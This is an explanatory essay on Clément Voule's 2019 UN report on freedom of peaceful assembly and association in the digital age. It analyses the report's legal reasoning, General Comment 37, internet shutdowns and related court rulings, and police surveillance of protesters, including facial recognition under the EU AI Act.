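# Clément Voule's 2019 UN report on freedom of assembly in the digital age

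## What the report is, and how it protects organising online

*Rights to freedom of peaceful assembly and of association* (A/HRC/41/41, 2019) is a 20-page report by Clément Nyaletsossi Voule to the United Nations Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected member states. It covers how people use digital technology to protest, meet and run organisations, and how governments and companies obstruct them. Voule's main legal conclusion is that international law protects assembly and association whatever technology people use. Assembly means gathering for a shared purpose, as in a protest, and association means forming or joining a lasting group, such as a trade union.

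### The special rapporteur and the making of the report

Voule, a human rights lawyer from Togo, was the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association from 2018 to 2024. A special rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on one subject. The expert can write to governments about alleged violations, visit countries whose governments agree, and publish findings, but cannot order a state to do anything. Between April 2018 and April 2019, Voule sent 130 communications to 60 states. He visited Tunisia and Armenia in late 2018.

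Consultations for the report began in Geneva in October 2018. Participants from five regions discussed, among other things, how to define the two rights in the digital space, according to the Geneva Academy's *A Successful Consultation on the Rights to Freedom of Peaceful Assembly* (2018). Voule then held meetings in Bangkok, Beirut, Mexico City, Silicon Valley, Nairobi and Copenhagen, and met separately with governments in Geneva. His public call for written evidence brought 14 submissions, ten from civil society organisations, two from technology companies and two from governments. Many of his country examples rest on letters of concern from UN experts or research by campaigning groups, and few rest on court findings.

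Voule presented the report in June 2019 alongside David Kaye, the special rapporteur on freedom of expression. The press summary, UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Discusses Freedom of Opinion and Expression*, covers the states' replies but names few of the states. Armenia and Tunisia spoke mainly about his visits. Armenia offered to discuss public rallies over environmental issues openly, and Tunisia pointed to the guarantees in its constitution. Some delegations found the growth of state control over digital tools extremely worrying. One replied that the right to use information technology was not absolute and had to take account of the interests of society and the state. Another stressed national security, and several warned UN experts against politicisation and value judgements on states. The delegations disagreed over how far a state may restrict the rights online, but none in the summary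 denied that they apply there. Voule replied that vague definitions of cybercrime often restricted civil society, although the laws targeted criminals.

### Articles 21 and 22 and the three-part test

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty binding on the states that have joined it, protects peaceful assembly in article 21 and association in article 22. Under each article, a state must not interfere with the right without justification, and must take active steps so that people can use it. Voule argues that in the digital age these steps include narrowing gaps in internet access, such as the gap between men and women, and preventing undue interference by businesses and other private parties. Victims of undue restrictions must also have an effective remedy.

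Neither right is absolute. A restriction is lawful if it passes a three-part test, and the state has to prove that it does.

The restriction must have a basis in law clear enough for people to tell beforehand whether an act would break the law and what the consequences would be. *General comment No. 37* (2020) adds that the law may not give officials unfettered discretion. The comment is an interpretation of article 21 by the UN Human Rights Committee, the 18 independent experts who monitor the Covenant.

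The restriction must also pursue an aim on the Covenant's closed list: national security, public safety, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others.

Finally, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate to that aim. It is necessary only if it meets a pressing social need and is the least intrusive measure that would work. Proportionality means weighing the restriction's harm to the right against its benefit. If the harm is greater, the restriction is unlawful even if no less intrusive measure exists.

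Bangladesh's Digital Security Act 2018 shows how the test applies. The Act barred people from using electronic devices to damage harmony between communities, to "create instability or disorder", or in a way that disturbed law and order or was "about to disturb" it. Suppose a student in the country's road-safety movement, one of the youth movements Voule cites, posts the time and place of a march that will block a junction. She cannot tell whether the post is a crime, because there is no measure of "instability" and "about to disturb" makes her guilt depend on an official's prediction of what other people will do. Voule objects to this vagueness because the authorities could treat a call for a peaceful assembly as creating instability.

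The Act does better on the second part, since public order is a listed aim. The Human Rights Committee warns, however, that "public order" and "law and order" do not mean the same thing. A prosecution of the student would fail again on the third part, because the police can redirect traffic around a junction, which intrudes far less than putting an organiser on trial. By contrast, Article 20 of the Covenant requires states to prohibit incitement such as a post urging readers to burn down a minority's houses. Bangladesh could punish that post under a law that defined the offence precisely, but the Act was worded so loosely that it also covered the student's post.

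Bangladesh's parliament replaced the Act with a Cyber Security Act in 2023, and an interim government replaced that with a Cyber Security Ordinance in 2025.

A government can also name a listed aim while pursuing another. Venezuela convicted an opposition leader of incitement to violence for calling on social media for protests against the government. Preventing violence is a legitimate aim, so whether the conviction was justified depends on what the leader urged people to do. The Human Rights Committee says incitement requires credible evidence that someone is inciting others to use violence and that violence is likely to follow. A call to demonstrate against a government does not meet that standard by itself. Voule lists the case among prosecutions in which, he argues, states too often invoke security and public order to stifle dissent.

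Voule also cites a Saudi case in which a founding member of the Saudi Civil and Political Rights Association reportedly received eight years in prison, partly for "inciting public opinion against the rulers" and for signing online statements that called on people to demonstrate. The charges show that the aim was to shield rulers from public opinion, which is not on any list of legitimate aims. However, the legal basis for Voule's criticism is weaker than his wording suggests. He writes that such prosecutions directly infringe articles 21 and 22, but Saudi Arabia has not joined the Covenant, so criticism of it has to rest on other texts, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is not a treaty.

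Voule concluded from these cases that nobody should face criminal, civil or administrative liability for organising, advocating or joining a peaceful protest. The Human Rights Committee was later more guarded: it expects organisers to comply with legal requirements and allows proportionate sanctions for their own unlawful conduct.

### The internet as a tool and as a place

In paragraph 11, Voule writes that technology helps people exercise their rights to peaceful assembly and association offline and also gives them virtual spaces in which to exercise them. In paragraph 28, he concludes that the law protects these rights in person, through today's technologies and "through technologies that will be invented in the future". He cites a 2011 article by Douglas Rutzen and Jacob Zenn for this wording. For the conclusion itself, he relies mainly on a series of UN resolutions under which people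 have the same rights online as offline.

Those resolutions only partly support Voule's argument. In 2018 the Council recognised that protection for assemblies "may apply to analogous interactions taking place online", while Voule said that it does. A rule of equal protection also does not settle which online activities count as assemblies, and he did not define the term.

The Armenian revolution of 2018 is a clear example of people using the internet as a tool to organise physical assemblies. During his visit, Voule heard that social media, live-streaming and messaging apps had played a key part in the protests that led the prime minister to resign. People used the hashtags #MyStep and #MerzhirSerzhin to share information and gather support, bypassing the government-controlled media. Because the assemblies themselves were in the street, the state would have interfered with freedom of assembly,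 even as traditionally understood, if it had blocked the hashtags.

#MeToo had no street at its centre. From 2017 survivors of sexual violence told their stories under the hashtag, which people reportedly used more than 19 million times within a year. If the internet is only a tool, they were not assembling and article 21 does not cover them. Article 19 of the Covenant, on freedom of expression, would still protect each post under a similar test. But assembly brings further duties: the state has to facilitate the gathering, protect participants from hostile members of the public, and refrain from blaming all of them for the violence of a few.

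In *The Right of Peaceful Assembly* (2020), Michael Hamilton, who teaches the law of protest at the University of East Anglia, proposes defining an assembly as "an intentional gathering by two or more people". His definition includes gatherings in private and online spaces. Participants must intend primarily to be present with others, and anything they say is secondary to the gathering.

A video meeting easily qualifies as an assembly, because the participants choose to meet, are there at the same time and can answer one another. Hamilton answers the objection that a gathering needs bodies in one place by arguing that people online do have bodies, and inhabit physical and virtual space at once. He grants that a crowd in a square may do things for democracy that an online meeting cannot, but does not think this settles what article 21 covers.

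Treating online meetings as assemblies also carries a risk, because a government may use that definition to demand a permit. Singapore, for example, fined the activist Jolovan Wham for an unauthorised indoor assembly in 2016 at which Joshua Wong, an activist in Hong Kong, spoke by Skype. *The Right of Peaceful Assembly in Online Spaces*, a February 2020 submission to the Human Rights Committee by Hamilton, Dixon and colleagues, cites the case as a failure to protect remote participation. Hamilton proposes keeping definitions that protect assemblies separate from definitions that regulate them, so that a gathering can count as an assembly under article 21 even when the state should not interfere with it.

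Hashtags are harder to classify as assemblies. Hamilton regards linking messages by hashtag as fundamentally expressive, and by that standard most of #MeToo was publication, spread over months, by people who had not arranged to meet. Yet a hashtag or a platform can also serve as a venue. Hamilton gives the example of a 2018 Pride event in Nigeria, which the organisers held on Twitter so that people could join safely from home. In their submission, Hamilton and colleagues asked for a looser standard that would not require people to be online at exactly the same time, because nobody reading a thread can tell whether two users are there at once. Under that standard, the first days of #MeToo might count as an assembly, though it is hard to say when it ended.

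Thousands of people might coordinate to send messages to a ministry at noon until its server fails. Hamilton and colleagues compare some disruption of this sort with sit-ins and occupations, and asked the Committee to state that it was not violence and deserved some toleration. The comparison only works if real people are taking part. One operator with ten thousand automated accounts has not gathered anyone, and may well be disrupting other people's gathering. Hamilton, McPherson and Srinivasan, in *'Deal with me, here I stand!'*, mention the suspicion that bots swamped the Mexican hashtag #YaMeCansé in 2014, which would have made it hard for users to talk to each other. Voule repeats an earlier UN finding that the authorities in Oman flooded Twitter with hashtags to disrupt discussion. It is doubtful that even a flood of messages from real people is an assembly, because the senders share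 a target and a time, but on Hamilton's definition they would also need some way of being present to one another.

### General Comment 37

In the report's last recommendation, paragraph 96, Voule asks the Human Rights Committee to consider the report when drafting a general comment on article 21. A general comment is the Committee's published interpretation of the Covenant. Hamilton calls it authoritative, but it does not bind states as the treaty does. The International Court of Justice held in *Diallo* (2010) that it did not have to follow the Committee's reading of the Covenant but should give it great weight. Committee members are careful about their standing. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3684th meeting* (2019), Yuval Shany asked for the word "jurisprudence" to be removed from the draft, saying that it would raise the question of whether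 the Committee was quasi-judicial and that some states would object.

The drafting began with a half-day discussion on 20 March 2019, according to UN Geneva (2020), the same day that Voule consulted governments in the same city. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, led the work. He brought a weaker version of Voule's claim into the text on 26 July 2019, a month after the Council debate. In the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3646th meeting* (2019), Heyns refers to Voule's report and adds that it was not yet clear whether offline limitations also applied online. His new paragraph provided that "comparable human rights protection may also apply" to collective expression through digital means, which it did not call an assembly. By November the members had removed "may" but kept "comparable".

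Hamilton, McPherson and Srinivasan describe criticism from opposing sides. Gerald Neuman, a law professor and former Committee member, argued in February 2020 that the Committee needed to think further before placing wholly online gatherings under article 21, and to do much more work before writing rules for them. He advised it to leave the matter open. Amnesty International and other organisations objected to the word "comparable" because it could imply that the protection came from some other right. Hamilton, McPherson and Srinivasan, who took part in the consultations, saw a danger in treating online and physical assemblies as equivalents, because a government could then ban a march and direct the marchers to a website.

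Heyns later said that he had been sceptical about online assemblies at first. He changed his mind during the consultations, which included a workshop in Cambridge in December 2019, because so many in-person interactions had moved online. UN Geneva's *Second Reading of Draft General Comment on the Right of Peaceful Assembly* records that the second reading opened in March 2020, after 122 submissions. At this reading, the Committee added "online" to the places in which article 21 protects assemblies. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) had proposed the addition, and its *Draft General Comment no. 37 includes more protection for online assemblies* (2020) lists Voule among the supporters.

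At the same reading, the members rejected the word "intentional" in the definition of an assembly, partly because they feared it would exclude spontaneous protests. Hamilton objects that without intention, a queue at a bus stop could qualify as an assembly. The omission matters more online, where intention was the way to tell a meeting from a mass of separate posts. The pandemic then prevented the members from meeting in person, so they finished the text online (UN Human Rights Committee, 2020).

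The Committee's final text comes much closer to Voule's position. Paragraph 6 protects peaceful assemblies "outdoors, indoors and online", and paragraph 10 recognises that people may assemble wholly or partly online. Paragraph 13 still treats physical gatherings as the normal case, but extends article 21 to "remote participation in, and organisation of, assemblies". The footnote to that sentence cites only Voule's report, A/HRC/41/41. Voule called the result a "truly landmark affirmation".

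The Committee left out some safeguards. Hamilton and colleagues point out that the final version lacks a sentence from an earlier draft, which said that people's ability to communicate online was no ground for restricting assemblies in person. If a government tells marchers to protest online instead, they can still rely on paragraph 22, which says that participants must as far as possible be within "sight and sound" of their audience.

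The Committee also did not settle what counts as participation, which is disputed even offline. In *Tikhonov v. Kazakhstan* (November 2020), it found that Kazakhstan had violated article 21, as well as freedom of expression, by fining a journalist for covering a demonstration. Heyns objected in a separate opinion that article 21 covers only participants. The same problem arises online with people who watch a live-stream of a protest or like its page.

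Article 21 protects much online organising whether or not a hashtag can ever be a place of assembly. Under paragraph 33 of the Committee's text, it covers activities outside the gathering that are integral to it, such as planning, raising resources, spreading information about the event and broadcasting from it. Under paragraph 34, this includes online activities, and states must not block or hinder internet connectivity in relation to peaceful assemblies. The Armenian hashtags and the Bangladeshi student's post come under these two paragraphs.

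## Internet shutdowns and blocked websites

Governments restrict internet access in several ways, from cutting off a whole country to taxing social media use. Voule condemned some of these measures outright and others only with qualifications.

### Five kinds of restriction

A full shutdown cuts all internet access in an area, and sometimes the telephone network too. In 2019 Voule wrote that network shutdowns clearly violate international law and "cannot be justified in any circumstances". He asked states to keep internet and mobile services running at all times, including during civil unrest, and to repeal any law that allows shutdowns.

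A platform ban blocks a service such as Facebook or WhatsApp but leaves the rest of the internet working. Voule listed social media bans among "network disruptions", but did not say whether his absolute verdict on "network shutdowns" covered them. He also gave no separate verdict on throttling, which makes the internet too slow for sharing video or live-streaming. Voule's follow-up report, *Ending Internet shutdowns* (2021), defined a shutdown to include both platform bans and throttling. One of its examples is Belarus, where the authorities slowed social media in Minsk during the Sunday protests of late 2020.

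Governments also block individual websites. Saudi Arabia blocked the site of the #Women2Drive campaign in 2013, and China's firewall blocks foreign content containing terms such as "democracy" and "human rights". Voule said that blocking entire websites is "in general" an extreme and disproportionate measure, because associations use their sites to publish research, recruit members, raise money and report abuses. Blocking a site simply because it criticises the government also lacks a legitimate aim.

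The words "in general" allow for exceptions, but Voule recommends that states end all blocking of websites belonging to civil society organisations and human rights defenders. If one page of an association's site urges readers to kill a named official, the state may act against that page, but blocking the whole site would also block its lawful content. The European Court of Human Rights addressed a similar problem in *Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), where a block on an illegal website had also made a lawful one unreachable. According to *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), the court ruled that a block must strictly target the illegal content and is arbitrary if it also affects lawful sites. This standard is less strict than Voule's recommendation. However, network operators often cannot block a single page of an encrypted site, so the state would have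 to ask the owner or the hosting company to remove it.

Voule was mildest about taxes on social media, which leave services running but make them too expensive for some people. He quoted a warning that low-income Ugandans would have to spend nearly 40 per cent of their average monthly income on one gigabyte of data. But he accepted that there may be legitimate economic reasons for such taxes, and said only that they "may raise concerns of necessity or proportionality". Uganda replaced its daily social media tax in 2021 with a 12 per cent tax on internet data.

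### How many shutdowns there are

Voule took his figures from Access Now, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against shutdowns. It recorded 27 disruptions linked to protests in 2016, 37 in 2017 and at least 40 in 2018. India accounted for 64 of these 104.

Access Now's *Shutdown Tracker Optimization Project (STOP)* (2017) sets out rules for counting shutdowns. One shutdown is an intentional disruption of more than an hour, or a series of disruptions with the same circumstances, justification, method and perpetrator. If a government cuts the internet every night for a week because of one protest, that counts as one shutdown. Full cuts, throttling and bans on two-way communication platforms all count, but blocked news sites do not. Access Now records what it believes to be the actual cause separately from the government's stated reason.

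The figures therefore measure roughly how often authorities decided to disrupt the internet, but not how many people lost access or for how long. A two-hour cut in one town counts as much as a national blackout lasting months. Records are also more complete for some countries than others. Access Now attributes India's high totals partly to courts requiring authorities to publish their shutdown orders, while in Myanmar the army has probably imposed hundreds of local shutdowns that nobody has documented. The publication requirement cannot explain India's lead in the figures in Voule's 2019 report, however, because the Supreme Court imposed it only in 2020.

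In Access Now's latest annual count, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) found at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025. This total covers all causes, including 125 shutdowns during armed conflict and 11 meant to stop cheating in exams. The closest match to Voule's 40 is the 64 shutdowns during protests and political instability, which occurred in 19 countries. The comparison is loose because this category is broader and Access Now has been adding platform bans that it used to miss. The increase has not been steady. Voule reported 79 protest-related shutdowns between January 2019 and May 2021, or about 33 a year, which is fewer than in 2018.

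Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) puts India far ahead by number of shutdowns but ranks China first by number of days under a shutdown.

### The argument for a ban without exceptions

Voule's argument in paragraphs 52 and 53 of the 2019 report has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A restriction on assembly or association is lawful only if it passes the whole of the three-part test.
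2. "In most cases", shutdown orders lack a legal basis. Where a law exists, it is often vague and without adequate independent oversight.
3. Governments usually cite national security or public order, which are legitimate aims, but shutdowns are a disproportionate and "generally ineffective" way of achieving them.
4. The harm outweighs the supposed benefits. Shutdowns disrupt business and emergency services, often cause chaos, and prevent people from dispelling rumours or contacting their families.
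5. Therefore, no shutdown can ever be justified.

Voule's case for an absolute ban on shutdowns depends on his unqualified claim that they are disproportionate. The lack of a legal basis cannot support such a ban, because a parliament could pass a precise law and put a judge in charge of applying it. General ineffectiveness cannot support it either, since a measure that usually fails may sometimes work. For the claim of disproportionality to justify an absolute ban, Voule must also assume either that the harm of a shutdown exceeds its benefit in every possible case, or that a fixed rule against shutdowns works better than case-by-case decisions, even if the rule is occasionally wrong.

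Suppose mobs in one town are killing members of a minority and using their phones to share the victims' addresses. Under a clear law, a judge allows the police to cut mobile data in the town for three hours, while voice calls and emergency numbers keep working. The cut has a legal basis, and saving lives is a legitimate aim. The rioters cannot rely on article 21, because the UN Human Rights Committee does not regard a gathering as peaceful once serious violence is widespread within it. But article 21 still protects a peaceful vigil elsewhere in town, and everyone who loses access still has the right to freedom of expression.

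Cutting off mobile data is necessary only if nothing less intrusive would work, such as sending officers to the threatened streets or arresting the people directing the mobs. If the police have too few officers, and the mobs cannot find their victims without mobile data, a three-hour cut may well do more good than harm. It could also make matters worse, because the mobs may already know the addresses and the victims may be using the same apps to warn each other. Still, it is hard to argue that a shutdown must always do more harm than good.

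Parliaments have good reasons to ban shutdowns altogether. Officials order them in a hurry, with poor information and sometimes with abuses of their own to hide. Rosson and Anthonio found that authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns in 2025, and that most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. If a law allows shutdowns during riots, a government could also use it against peaceful marches. But these reasons do not show that the Covenant already bans shutdowns, because articles 21 and 22 require the authorities to weigh each restriction on its facts.

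In his follow-up report, Voule addressed governments that shut down networks under the "misconception" that this helps public order. He called shutdowns "disproportionate by default" and recommended mediation, negotiation and dialogue instead. Those methods work better for a tense demonstration than for a mob that is already killing people. He also went further than in 2019 by asking states to both prohibit and punish the use of shutdowns.

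### Narrower rules from other UN bodies

In paragraph 34 of General Comment 37, the UN Human Rights Committee bans hindering connectivity only "in relation to peaceful assemblies", so the ban does not cover riots. It does cover measures aimed at one area or one technology, such as platform bans and throttling during a march. The Committee adds that restrictions on systems for spreading information must meet the test for freedom of expression, which implies that some could pass. Voule cites paragraph 34 as confirmation that shutdowns fail every condition for restricting assemblies, but the Committee's wording is weaker than that.

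OHCHR also stopped short of Voule's position, which it cites. It agrees that blanket shutdowns can never be justified. However, it accepts that a state may shut down a particular communications service in "the most exceptional circumstances", as a last resort. Any shutdown must then meet six conditions:

- a clear and public law authorises it;
- it is necessary for a legitimate aim;
- it is proportionate, and as narrow as possible in duration, area and services affected;
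- a court or another independent body approves it beforehand;
- the authorities announce it in advance, with its legal basis, scope and duration;
- people whose rights it affects can seek redress, even after it ends.

Under these rules, the police in the riot might lawfully block the one messaging app the mobs are using. It is less clear whether they could cut all mobile data, because OHCHR does not define "blanket" and a three-hour cut in one town is much narrower than a national blackout. Advance notice would be a problem in either case, because it would give the mobs time to switch to another app.

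### What courts have decided

In the two best-known rulings, both from 2020, courts condemned particular shutdowns but did not adopt the ban Voule called for. In *Amnesty International v. Togo*, the court of ECOWAS, a bloc of West African states, considered a three-day shutdown during protests in September 2017. It held that Togo had violated freedom of expression, and it ordered compensation. Togo had no law authorising the shutdown, so the court did not have to decide whether a state with a precise law could order one. The court also based its ruling on freedom of expression, although the shutdown was aimed at assemblies.

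Togo restricted the internet again despite the judgment. When protests broke out in June 2025, the authorities blocked Facebook, Signal, Telegram and YouTube. Rosson and Anthonio report that they also slowed the internet from nine in the morning until midnight every day from 1 July to 5 September. In the same year, the ECOWAS court declared a shutdown in Senegal unlawful.

*Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* concerned the months-long internet shutdown that India imposed on Kashmir in August 2019. The Supreme Court held that indefinite shutdowns are unconstitutional and that the government may not use shutdowns to suppress dissent. It required the authorities to publish every shutdown order and review it regularly. But temporary shutdowns remained lawful under these conditions, and the court did not order the government to restore service in Kashmir.

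India has only partly complied. Access Now lists the home departments of five Indian states and territories among its sources, so some authorities make information available. In 2023, however, Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, reported that 18 states had shut down the internet since the ruling and that 11 of them had not published their orders. Indian organisations also told OHCHR that the review bodies are not independent of the government. Shutdowns remain common in India, with 65 from all causes in 2025.

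Higher courts have overturned two other rulings against shutdowns, according to OHCHR. The Islamabad High Court in Pakistan ruled against shutdowns in 2018, but its decision was overturned in 2020. A court in Jakarta found Indonesia's shutdowns in Papua illegal in 2020, and Voule welcomed the ruling in his follow-up report, but it was overturned in 2021.

### Whether shutdowns calm unrest

Evidence from India gives some support to Voule's claim that shutdowns often backfire. In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), Jan Rydzak compared how protests developed from day to day with and without a shutdown. Violence tended to increase during shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. Rydzak argues that a peaceful march needs more coordination than a riot, so people who cannot communicate turn to more chaotic tactics.

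This correlation does not establish that shutdowns cause violence. Officials tend to cut the internet where they already expect trouble, and the violence might have grown anyway. Counts of unrest often come from press reports, which become less reliable when reporters are offline. Even if violence rises on average after shutdowns, a particular shutdown may have saved lives. OHCHR observes that violence spiked after many of the shutdowns that governments justified by public safety or national security, but it does not say how many or compare them with similar unrest where the internet stayed on.

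Events in Nepal in 2025 are easier to interpret because the restriction came before the unrest. On 4 September the government banned 26 social media platforms that had not met new registration requirements. The ban set off mass protests, which soon turned against corruption and the government's handling of the economy. More than 75 people reportedly died. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. Given the protesters' other grievances, the ban was probably the trigger but not the only cause.

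Iran, a party to the Covenant, imposed a near-total national blackout on 8 January 2026, during mass protests. It was still in force more than 90 hours later, according to TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world's population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026), and the government was reportedly also targeting Starlink satellite connections. UN Geneva (2026) reported that the blackout severely limited citizens' and journalists' ability to share information. By 12 February, a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 deaths in the unrest, with more than 11,730 further cases under investigation. These figures can't show how many people would have died with the internet on. The blackout was still unlawful even by OHCHR's more permissive standard, because it cut off a whole country.

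## Surveillance of protesters, including facial recognition

Governments watch protesters by collecting data from their phones, hacking their accounts, joining their online groups and identifying their faces. In 2019 Voule called for a ban on some of this surveillance and strict limits on the rest. Which rule applies depends mainly on whether the authorities suspect a particular person of a serious crime.

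### Indiscriminate and targeted surveillance

Indiscriminate surveillance monitors everyone at a place or on a network without individual suspicion. In paragraphs 57 and 76, Voule asks states to prohibit its use against people exercising their rights to assembly and association, online and in the street. He allows targeted surveillance, which singles out particular people, if there is reasonable suspicion that they are committing or planning serious crimes and judges supervise it closely. In paragraph 77, he adds that it must be limited in time, with independent authorisation beforehand and continuing review, and that states should notify people if surveillance breaches their rights.

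That paragraph also requires states to adopt targeted surveillance "openly", which is hard to apply literally because police cannot warn a suspect before tapping his phone. The condition makes sense if it means the law and general practice must be public, while individual warrants may stay secret for a time.

The prohibition clearly covers bulk collection of communications records. These records show who contacted whom, when and from where, so an analyst can map a protest movement without reading any messages. Voule calls the bulk collection of all such records "inherently disproportionate".

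He also objects to IMSI catchers, devices that imitate mobile phone masts so that nearby phones connect to them and reveal identifying numbers. Police can use one to collect data from thousands of phones at a demonstration. A search for one suspect's phone is harder to classify as targeted or indiscriminate, because police cannot find that phone without also collecting numbers from the phones around it.

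Spyware such as Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, gives its operator access to a person's messages, location and activities. Although this surveillance is highly targeted, Voule lists spyware attacks on activists among measures that have no legitimate aim. According to the United Nations, reporting in 2021 identified at least 189 journalists and 85 human rights defenders as Pegasus targets. The figures come partly from a leaked list of potential and actual targets, so some of these people may never have had spyware on their phones.

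Voule did not ask for a complete ban on spyware. The police might meet his conditions if a judge authorised its use against someone reasonably suspected of planning to bomb a march. They would still have to show that a less intrusive method, such as tapping the suspect's calls, would not work. Spyware also exposes the messages of everyone who writes to the suspect.

Police who infiltrate an online group may monitor its members without individual suspicion, for example by joining a protest group's chat under a false name and recording what all 500 members say. They may also contact one member suspected of a serious crime, such as buying explosives. Voule's examples involve no serious crime. The Egyptian authorities reportedly infiltrated the dating app Grindr to identify and arrest LGBT activists, and the authorities in Brazil used Tinder to form relationships with women involved in protests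 and then watch them.

### How far the prohibition covers facial recognition

Facial recognition software turns the face in an image into a numerical template and compares it with templates of stored faces. It calculates the probability that two faces belong to the same person, and the user sets the minimum probability that counts as a match. A lower minimum finds more wanted people but also produces more false matches.

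Voule discussed facial recognition in only one sentence, in paragraph 56, where he wrote that its use at large cultural events, major sporting events, music festivals and political gatherings "raises proportionality concerns". He did not mention it in his recommendations. Any ban on facial recognition at protests therefore has to come from his general prohibition in paragraph 76, or from paragraph 78, which applies the same principles to new forms of surveillance.

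In live scanning, cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list within seconds. The software has to analyse every face to find the people on the list, though police can argue that the scanning is targeted because the system alerts them only to people they are looking for.

In a hypothetical march of 20,000 people, four are on a watch list of people suspected of serious crimes. If facial recognition software scans every marcher and makes one false match per 1,000 faces, it will produce about 20 false alerts. Even if it also recognises all four suspects, about five out of six alerts will be wrong.

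Better software can nearly eliminate this problem. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025, and at that rate scanning the march would probably produce none. But the police would still have scanned 19,996 people who were under no suspicion. Live scanning of a march is therefore indiscriminate however accurate it is, so Voule's general prohibition covers it, even though his sentence about facial recognition is much milder.

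The prohibition covers some later searches of recorded footage, depending on whose face the police are searching for. If a marcher throws a petrol bomb, officers can compare a still image of that person with photographs of people arrested in the past. Voule's rules allow this search under judicial supervision because the police already have reasonable suspicion of a serious crime. The prohibition does cover running every face in the recording through a database to find out who attended, because that is as indiscriminate as live scanning.

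Privacy International (2026), a campaigning organisation, warns that police could later use stored protest footage to build a new watch list of people who attend protests, or to follow an unidentified protester's face across cameras from a rally to a home or car. The organisation's *Prosecuted for Protesting* (2025) reports that unlawfully collected surveillance data is increasingly being used against protesters in court.

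### The police case for scanning

Police have long searched crowds for wanted people, often using photographs, and marchers already show their faces to strangers. Facial recognition software makes the search faster, and police can set it to delete the facial templates of people who do not match. It may save lives if it finds a man wanted for a stabbing before he reaches the crowd. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts in General Comment 37 that surveillance technologies can help detect threats of violence and so protect the public.

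Facial recognition software can check everyone on a march against a watch list of thousands, far more faces than an officer could remember. Deleting the facial templates reduces the harm, but marchers cannot tell whether the police have done so or who is on the list. If the list includes organisers of earlier protests, even a correct match can expose someone for lawful activity.

To pass the necessity test, the police must show that scanning would find the suspects and that no less intrusive method would. In the invented example, they already have photographs of the four suspects. If they also have names and addresses, they can arrest them at home, or place officers who know them along the route. Scanning is also least reliable against people who plan violence, because they have the most reason to cover their faces. The police could ask for a ban on masks, but that would remove everyone's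 anonymity. Under paragraph 60 of the UN Human Rights Committee's text, states should let participants remain anonymous unless their conduct gives reasonable grounds for arrest or there are similarly compelling reasons.

The police have a much stronger case for facial recognition if one suspect has threatened to attack the march, has left his known address and can be recognised only from a photograph. Scanning faces at the entrances for one afternoon may then be the least intrusive measure that would work, and it would restrict freedom of assembly less than cancelling the march. Voule's prohibition makes no exception for this situation. A case-by-case test of proportionality might allow the scanning if the watch list contained only that suspect and the police deleted everyone else's data immediately.

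### Later rules on facial recognition

In 2020 OHCHR was far more explicit than Voule. It told states never to use facial recognition to identify people peacefully taking part in an assembly, arguing that the technology interferes with the privacy of everyone in view. It also called for a moratorium on the technology's use at peaceful assemblies, at least until authorities could show that it met data protection standards and had no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination.

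These two recommendations are hard to reconcile, because "never" implies a permanent ban and a moratorium is temporary. The most plausible reading is that police might one day use the technology at a peaceful march to find a suspected criminal, but not to identify the other participants. OHCHR would let police use existing recordings to identify only participants suspected of serious crimes. Its general rule for targeted surveillance is looser than Voule's, because the suspected crime need not be serious and the rule also covers acts that amount to a specific threat to national security.

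The UN Human Rights Committee adopted part of this reasoning in July 2020 but not the ban. In paragraph 62, it states that people can have a right to privacy even at a public assembly, and that facial recognition may infringe that right by identifying individuals in a crowd. It calls for independent and transparent scrutiny of decisions to collect, share or keep participants' data. Under paragraph 61, states may never gather information to intimidate participants. A state can still argue under this text that a particular use of facial recognition is lawful.

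The European Court of Human Rights considered the use of facial recognition against a protester in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted protester. Police found images of him on the messaging service Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration. Glukhin argued that the police had used facial recognition to identify him from the images and then to locate him through live cameras. The European Court accepted this, partly because the Russian government did not explain how else the police had found him.

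The European court found violations of the protester's rights to private life and freedom of expression. Because his protest was peaceful and his offence minor, the court saw no pressing social need to use such intrusive technology. It added that using facial recognition against peaceful protesters could discourage others from protesting, and that live use requires the highest level of justification. But it did not ban the technology. It also did not have to decide whether police may scan a whole march for one violent suspect, because the man in this case had endangered nobody.

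The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, does answer that question. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
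- finding suspects in listed crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state must first pass a law permitting such use, and a court or independent authority must approve each operation, normally beforehand. In the invented example, the police could rely on the second exception to scan the march for the man who had threatened to attack it. The AI Act is therefore less strict than Voule's prohibition. It also allows later searches of footage under separate rules for high-risk systems, which require a link to a specific crime and, in most cases, official approval.

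Hungary shows how a government can try to get around such limits. In March 2025 its parliament targeted Pride marches by banning assemblies that breach the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors. Participants could be fined up to 200,000 forints, about 500 euros. Parliament also allowed police to use facial recognition for all petty offences. Anyone who joined a banned march was then committing an offence, so the police could claim grounds to suspect everyone in the crowd. Voule's rule would still forbid the scanning because it requires suspicion of a serious crime. Without the word "serious", a state could make indiscriminate surveillance count as targeted simply by making a march illegal.

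How the AI Act applies depends largely on how quickly the Hungarian authorities process the images. The ban on live identification also covers identification after a short delay, so police cannot avoid it by waiting a few minutes. A search days later may fall under the looser rules for recorded footage.

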